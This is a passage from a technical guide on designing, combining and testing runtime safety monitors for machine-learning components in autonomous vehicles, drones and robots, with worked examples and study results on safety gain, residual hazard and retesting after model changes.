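The extra risk need not be small under the formulas, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. In this example it doubles the chance of a dangerous decision. If a lane fault always misled the monitor, the result would be the same as having no monitor.

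How often both functions fail together again depends on common causes. The conditions allow the monitor to use lane detection because it has no direct connection to obstacle detection, but the two can still depend on the same source. In the system that Bansal and colleagues tested, both came from one learned driving model that used the same camera and laser scanner. Glare could therefore hide an obstacle and distort the detected lanes at the same time. The conditions prevent the monitor from using shared image preparation directly, but not from using lanes calculated from it. Before relying on this design, engineers need to measure how often lane detection fails when obstacle detection has failed.

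The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned system ignore a parked obstacle. Each setting had ten runs.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Monitor that doesn't use the lanes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor that uses the lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

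With an obstacle beside the lane, the new monitor usually released the accelerator instead of braking to a halt, and no design caused a collision. The gain from 1 to 7 routes is probably too large to be due to chance. But the tests used only correct lanes, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they measured the benefit of sharing information but not its drawbacks.

Information can also flow from the monitor to the model. Before it overrides an unsafe plan, the monitor can report where the obstacle is and let the model plan again. It then checks the new plan and brakes if that is unsafe too. This doesn't require trusting the model, because every plan still has to pass the monitor's check. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way by changing lanes early enough. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions in one system.

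A monitor that brakes for every nearby object may be unusable for a car in traffic, so controlled sharing between the monitor and the model is worth considering. The risk of sharing is harder to justify for the drone, because its monitor needs only a second thermometer.

### Conflicts between layers

Mechanisms that work well separately can undermine each other. Suppose the drone's thermometer fails in air at −3 °C and the software substitutes the training average of 12 °C. The model then outputs "safe". An output rule that forbids "safe" below 0 °C also reads the substitute, so it doesn't block the answer. The output rule should therefore use its own temperature source or check the flag that marks a substitute.

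A replacement value can also cause the software to reject correct readings. Suppose the thermometer fails for 60 seconds during a climb, and the software holds the last reading of 1 °C while the air cools to −1 °C. When the thermometer recovers, a rate-of-change check that allows 0.1 °C a second compares −1 °C with the held value and rejects the new reading. The software keeps using 1 °C, and each later reading differs from it even more. To prevent this, the permitted change has to grow with the time since the last real reading, reaching 6 °C after 60 seconds.

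Two layers may also respond to the same problem. In a hospital, an output check might withhold a doubtful dose and alert a clinician, while a failover gives a standard dose if no answer arrives within ten minutes. If the clinician gives a dose in the ninth minute and the failover doesn't register it, the patient receives two doses. One function should decide which response applies and cancel the others.

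Some mechanisms introduce errors that later layers accept as correct. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* discusses a method that enlarges the box a model draws around each detected object, so that the box always covers the whole object. The method doesn't help when the model misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge. A larger box may also extend into the car's lane and make a monitor brake for someone standing safely on the pavement.

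Layers can use up the same safety margin. Suppose a car's following distance includes 3 metres to spare. One function shortens the gap by 2 metres because the road has good grip, and another delays braking by 2 metres to give a smoother ride. Each change is safe alone, but together they exceed the margin by a metre. The paper warns of the same effect in air traffic, where small reductions in safety margin by separate systems can add up until operations are much riskier than the approved design. Each margin therefore needs one owner, who approves every mechanism that draws on it.

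## Testing the mechanisms before and during service

The drone comparison used invented rates, but a real team has to measure its own. Before service, the team must show that a mechanism catches the model's dangerous errors, that it acts early enough to prevent harm, and that its wrong interventions do not cause more harm than its right ones prevent. Counting detected errors tests only the first of these requirements.

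### A test plan in four steps

Engineers start with fault injection because it takes little effort. They deliberately corrupt data from recorded flights by freezing the temperature at 12 °C, deleting a minute of readings, switching Celsius to Fahrenheit or delaying one sensor by two seconds. They know the right response to each fault, so they can record whether the mechanism reacted, how long it took and what the system did next. The test set should also include undamaged recordings of a real frost, which the mechanism must not treat as a sensor fault.

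Next, the team samples the hazardous data region far more heavily than it occurs in service. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that a pass rate on randomly chosen inputs is not a good estimate for learned models, because some inputs are more likely than others to cause a failure. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, likewise recommend test data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases, chosen by people who did not develop the model and are trying to make it fail.

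Testing a rare condition more often than it occurs in service distorts the overall error rate, so the team has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Suppose it tests 1,000 flights in freezing air and finds 20 dangerous errors, then tests 1,000 in milder air and finds one. The raw rate is 21 in 2,000, or about 1 percent. If 4 percent of real flights encounter freezing air, the expected rate in service is 0.04 × 2% + 0.96 × 0.1%, or about 0.18 percent.

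The third step is to test the edges of the region. For a switch at 1 °C, engineers might test every tenth of a degree from −1 to 3 °C, in dry and in damp air, with the thermometer reading slightly high and slightly low. If they don't know where the edge is, they can search for it. Paterson and colleagues describe adding artificial fog to images of road signs until the detector no longer meets its safety requirement. The team then compares that fog level with the levels it expects on the road.

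Finally, the team runs the whole system on the hardware it will use. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer. Compression can change the model's outputs, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification tests on the device.

Simulation lets a team run the same journey with and without the mechanism. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, let a learned controller drive a simulated car until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each journey with a monitor that could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They credited the monitor only if the car avoided the collision, so a late detection counted as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that this method cannot reveal accidents caused by the monitor, such as a collision from behind after needless braking, because earlier alarms did not make the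 car brake.

### Judging a monitor by what happens to the system

The three measures from Guerin and colleagues include such harm. They give every test case a safety return, which is higher when the outcome is safer, and a mission return, which is higher when the system does more of its job. With averages taken over all test cases, the definitions are:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

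residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor

availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Suppose a drone makes 1,000 simulated flights and would never crash with a perfect model. Each flight has a safety return of 0 if the drone crashes and 1 otherwise, and a mission return of 1 if it makes the delivery and 0 otherwise.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
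|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 | 12 |
| Deliveries | 960 | 850 |

The safety gain is 28 / 1,000 = 0.028, the residual hazard is 0.012 and the availability cost is 0.110. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the model alone, here 0.040. If the monitor prevented 30 of the original 40 crashes but caused two new ones by making healthy drones land on a lake, a detection score would count all 30 prevented crashes, while the safety gain would use the net reduction of 28.

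The difference can be much larger. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when an object detector finds a pedestrian in its path. Their monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly. They ran the same scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
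|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When tested on single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5 percent of images. Over whole runs, it prevented about four of eight accidents but cut driving time by 80 percent. A full run lasted 220 images, and a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. False alarms came about once every 15 images, so few runs could get far. A car that could restart after a false alarm would lose less driving time.

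In another test, a drone that had lost its position chose a landing zone from a camera image, and a monitor re-examined each candidate zone at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when scored on the candidate zones, but only about a third when scored on where the drone came down. If the monitor rejects a good zone, there may be no other safe one, in which case the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute wherever it is.

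### The runway study

Dario and colleagues' study of runway detection applies these measures to several monitors on the same task, with a different monitor for each kind of data threat. One checks the operating domain, another checks four image properties, and a third checks the model's internal signals to catch familiar inputs on which this particular model still fails. This last monitor records the ranges of values that the network's last layer produces during correct detections, and rejects a detection whose values lie outside all of them.

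The images are synthetic views from Google Earth. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images showed a normal approach, and the team discarded the rest. It trained the model on 22 runways, tuned it on five others and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 more. Using different runways at each stage matters because images of the same runway are nearly identical. The team counted an answer as right only if the predicted and true outlines of the runway overlapped by at least 70 percent of their combined area. The usual threshold is 50 percent, so some of the 20.2 percent of answers counted as wrong were only imprecise.

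Together the monitors stopped 48 percent of these errors. The table shows how often the model was wrong on the rejected images, so readers can compare this result with random rejection.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model wrong on the rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% |

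Only the internal signals did clearly better than the 20 percent expected by chance. Rejecting 40.8 percent of images at random would have stopped about 41 percent of the errors, so most of the combined result came from rejecting so many images. The model did almost as well outside its specified domain as inside it, so the limits in the specification did not mark where it fails.

The order reversed when the team corrupted the test images. These are the results at the highest severity, as shares of all images.

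| Corruption | Model wrong | Errors passed by the image check | Errors passed by the internal-signal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Defocus blur | 61.6% | 0% | 48.6% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 0% | 76.9% |

The image check rejected every blurred or noisy image and about 95 percent of the foggy ones. The internal-signal monitor depends on the model's own processing, so noise that disrupts the model also disrupts the monitor. Dario and colleagues therefore run the image check first and apply the internal-signal monitor to the images that pass. A team that had tested only on clean images would have picked the internal-signal monitor and lost its protection as soon as the camera became noisy.

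The study scored each image separately. A landing involves a sequence of images, so these scores don't show how many of the errors would have endangered an aircraft.

### Monitors trained on damaged data

Fault injection can also produce the monitor itself. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, set out a method for this and tried it on a model that reads German speed-limit signs. They began with 4,110 images, on which the model was 98 percent accurate, and added haze and blur. Haze mixes each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

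x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where ε runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but fog). Five levels of haze and five of blur gave 25 versions of the data set, or 102,750 images. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on each version and labelled all its images accordingly.

| Model's accuracy on the version | Versions | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40 to 70% | 7 | Limit the top speed |
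| Below 40% | 3 | Hand over to a person or stop |

They then trained a second network to predict the label from a single image. In service, this network does not need the correct answer, because it predicts only whether the image resembles those on which the model did badly.

The monitor chose the right label for 92 percent of test images. A monitor that always chose "drive normally" would have scored 60 percent, since 15 of the 25 versions carry that label. The 92 percent is probably too high, because the researchers divided the images at random after damaging them, so copies of the same photograph could appear in both training and test data. The labels also describe the average image in a version, so a sign that the model misreads in clear air still counts as "drive normally". Vardal and colleagues present the example as a demonstration and note that real haze and blur are rarely uniform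 across an image. They suggest that a monitor for continuous video could warn only after several risky images, which would reduce false alarms but leave less time to respond.

Later monitors also learn from records of a system's own successes and failures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns readable rules from such records and also scores its monitor by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that follow spoken or written commands. It lists the combinations of action and object that proved unreliable in systematic tests, and can warn when a new command matches one.

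*ReAP* (2026) gives an idea of how well current monitors predict failures. Its monitor watches a robot arm for signs of failure and predicts whether the next action will cause one. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitor scored 0.71 at folding cloth, 0.80 at picking up cubes and 0.90 at stacking plates, at least as good as the six other monitors tested. Even at 0.90, it could miss one failure in ten and interrupt one success in ten, which is far from what a safety function needs.

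### How many tests without a miss

Suppose a monitor faces *n* dangerous cases and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with it at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Engineers call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 1 percent, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1 percent. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs about 470 cases to support the same 1 percent limit. If the team repairs the monitor after the miss, the count starts again, because the earlier cases tested a different monitor.

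These numbers are hard to reach when the region is small. Suppose 4 percent of the drone's flights pass through freezing air and the model makes a dangerous error on 10 percent of those. The table shows how many flights are needed to show a miss rate below 1 percent.

| What the monitor has to recognise | Flights needed in freezing air | Flights needed in the ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing air | 300 | 7,500 |
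| The model's errors in freezing air | 3,000 | 75,000 |

Testing a switch triggered by temperature takes a tenth as many flights as testing a monitor that looks for the model's errors, because every cold flight tests the switch. The team can reduce the number of flights further by replaying recorded winter weather or putting the thermometer in a cold chamber, if these resemble real flights closely enough.

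The rule fails when cases are not independent. If 300 images come from ten flights, and the monitor either works or fails for a whole flight, the team has ten trials and the limit is 26 percent. The result also holds only for the mix of cases tested, so tests on 300 dry, cold days provide no evidence about damp ones.

### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address the problem of mixed cases by keeping a separate record for each situation, such as rain at night. A model can collect this evidence in shadow mode, in which it runs on real data without controlling anything. With *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, and no prior opinion about the model, the estimated success rate is

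(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the system is only 80 percent sure that it is raining, it credits 0.8 of the observation to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

They tested this on a detector of people and vehicles in driving photographs. The table shows its results for people.

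| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the weakness in fog, even though it looks precise. If the 22 cases in fog are independent, even this small sample shows that the true rate there is almost certainly below one half. But each case is one person, and a photograph can show several, so some cases may come from the same foggy street and not be independent.

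The method depends on sorting cases correctly. If 50 clear-day cases, 33 of them detections, were misfiled as fog, the estimated success rate in fog would rise from 25 to 53 percent. The starting assumption also matters when there is little data. The test data contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, yet the formula still gives a success rate of 33 percent. A safety team should start from a more pessimistic assumption. If it assumes a 10 percent success rate before seeing the data, the estimate for the truck falls to about 7 percent.

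Herd and colleagues name further limits. The number of situations doubles with each two-valued condition, so ten such conditions make 1,024 records, many of them nearly empty. Failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes. Old observations count as much as new ones, so a detector that has recently become worse keeps its good record for a long time.

### Watching the mechanism in service

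In service, people usually don't know the right answer when the model makes a prediction. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works and found that teams therefore watch for drift as a substitute for accuracy. Drift can be a change in the inputs (as in an unusually cold winter), in the relationship between inputs and right answers (as when new rotors shed ice better), or in the mix of the model's answers.

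The simplest check is to count how often each mechanism triggers. If 4 percent of flights should meet freezing air, a month of 500 flights should trigger the drone's switch about 20 times, and chance would rarely push the count outside 11 to 29. However, cold days come in groups, which makes the count vary more, so the team should compare it with weather records before drawing a conclusion. If there are 35 triggers and 35 flights were in the cold, the mechanism works, but the operator is losing more service than planned. If only 20 flights were in the cold, the thermometer may be reading low. Too few triggers are more dangerous, because a thermometer stuck at a mild value would not trigger the switch even in freezing air.

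The log should record every intervention with its inputs, the model's answer, the mechanism's response and the outcome. Missed detections won't appear in the log because the mechanism did not intervene, so the team also has to examine a sample of cases without interventions, especially near the edge of the region.

Some problems do not show up in any measured rate. Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of a decision aid for prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could classify a tissue sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased area on the image. A monitor for wrong classifications would not have detected this, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

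### Testing again after a change

Retraining that makes a model safer can still make the whole system more dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues tested five versions of their learned controller, taken from successive stages of training, with the same monitor. The monitor used a laser scanner and conventional software. Each version drove 2,400 test journeys. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

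| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

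Training removed many of the situations the monitor could have handled and left more of those it could not. In heavier traffic, the better controller crashed 26 percent less often alone but 18 percent more often with the monitor. A team that assumed the monitor was as effective as before would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

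The study does not show how common the effect is, because these cars crashed every few kilometres and all five versions came from one training run. But a team cannot rule the effect out, so testing the model and the monitor separately is not enough after a change.

Retraining a component can move its errors to new places. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a camera-based aircraft controller that was retrained on its known failures. The controller then failed much less often on the runway that had supplied the training data, but on a runway at another airport it improved in some positions and got worse in others. A fixed guard around the old failure region would miss new failures outside it.

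A safety mechanism can fail when the rest of the system changes, even if the model stays the same. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested a shield, a safety check that overrides dangerous commands, on a simulated vehicle whose weight and brakes had changed. With its old settings, the shield failed to prevent some collisions, mainly when the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. Updating the settings eliminated the collisions but made the shield intervene more often when the brakes were weak.

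After any such change, the team should repeat the tests of the region and its edges, search again outside it, and rerun the complete system. Some test cases should be new each time, because developers tend to train on the failures they know, and a model can pass the old tests without having improved elsewhere.

### Signs of a wrong choice

A mechanism that passed its tests may still turn out to be the wrong choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent activation of safety filters among the signs of shrinking safety margins, even when no single event is a failure. The drone's log might contain such signs.

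| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism overrides the model far more often than planned | The guarded region is too wide, or conditions have changed | Compare triggers with measured weather, then redraw the region or improve the model there |
| Staff ignore or silence the alarms | Too few alarms are real | Measure the share of real alarms and add a second measurement before loosening the limit |
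| Substitute values stay in use for hours or return on every flight | A sensor has failed and nobody has repaired it, or the substitute has no time limit | Repair the sensor, and stop flights when the limit runs out |
| Errors appear just outside the region | The boundary is in the wrong place, or retraining has moved the errors | Test the edge again and move the boundary |

Errors just outside the region need the fastest response, because no mechanism guards against them. Suppose the drone's switch acts below 1 °C, and the model normally makes a dangerous error on 0.1 percent of flights in milder air. If the team finds six such errors in 200 flights between 1 and 3 °C, where it expected 0.2, chance is not a plausible cause. Raising the switch's threshold to 3 °C would cancel more deliveries, but it would protect these flights immediately while the team finds the temperature at which errors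 become more common.
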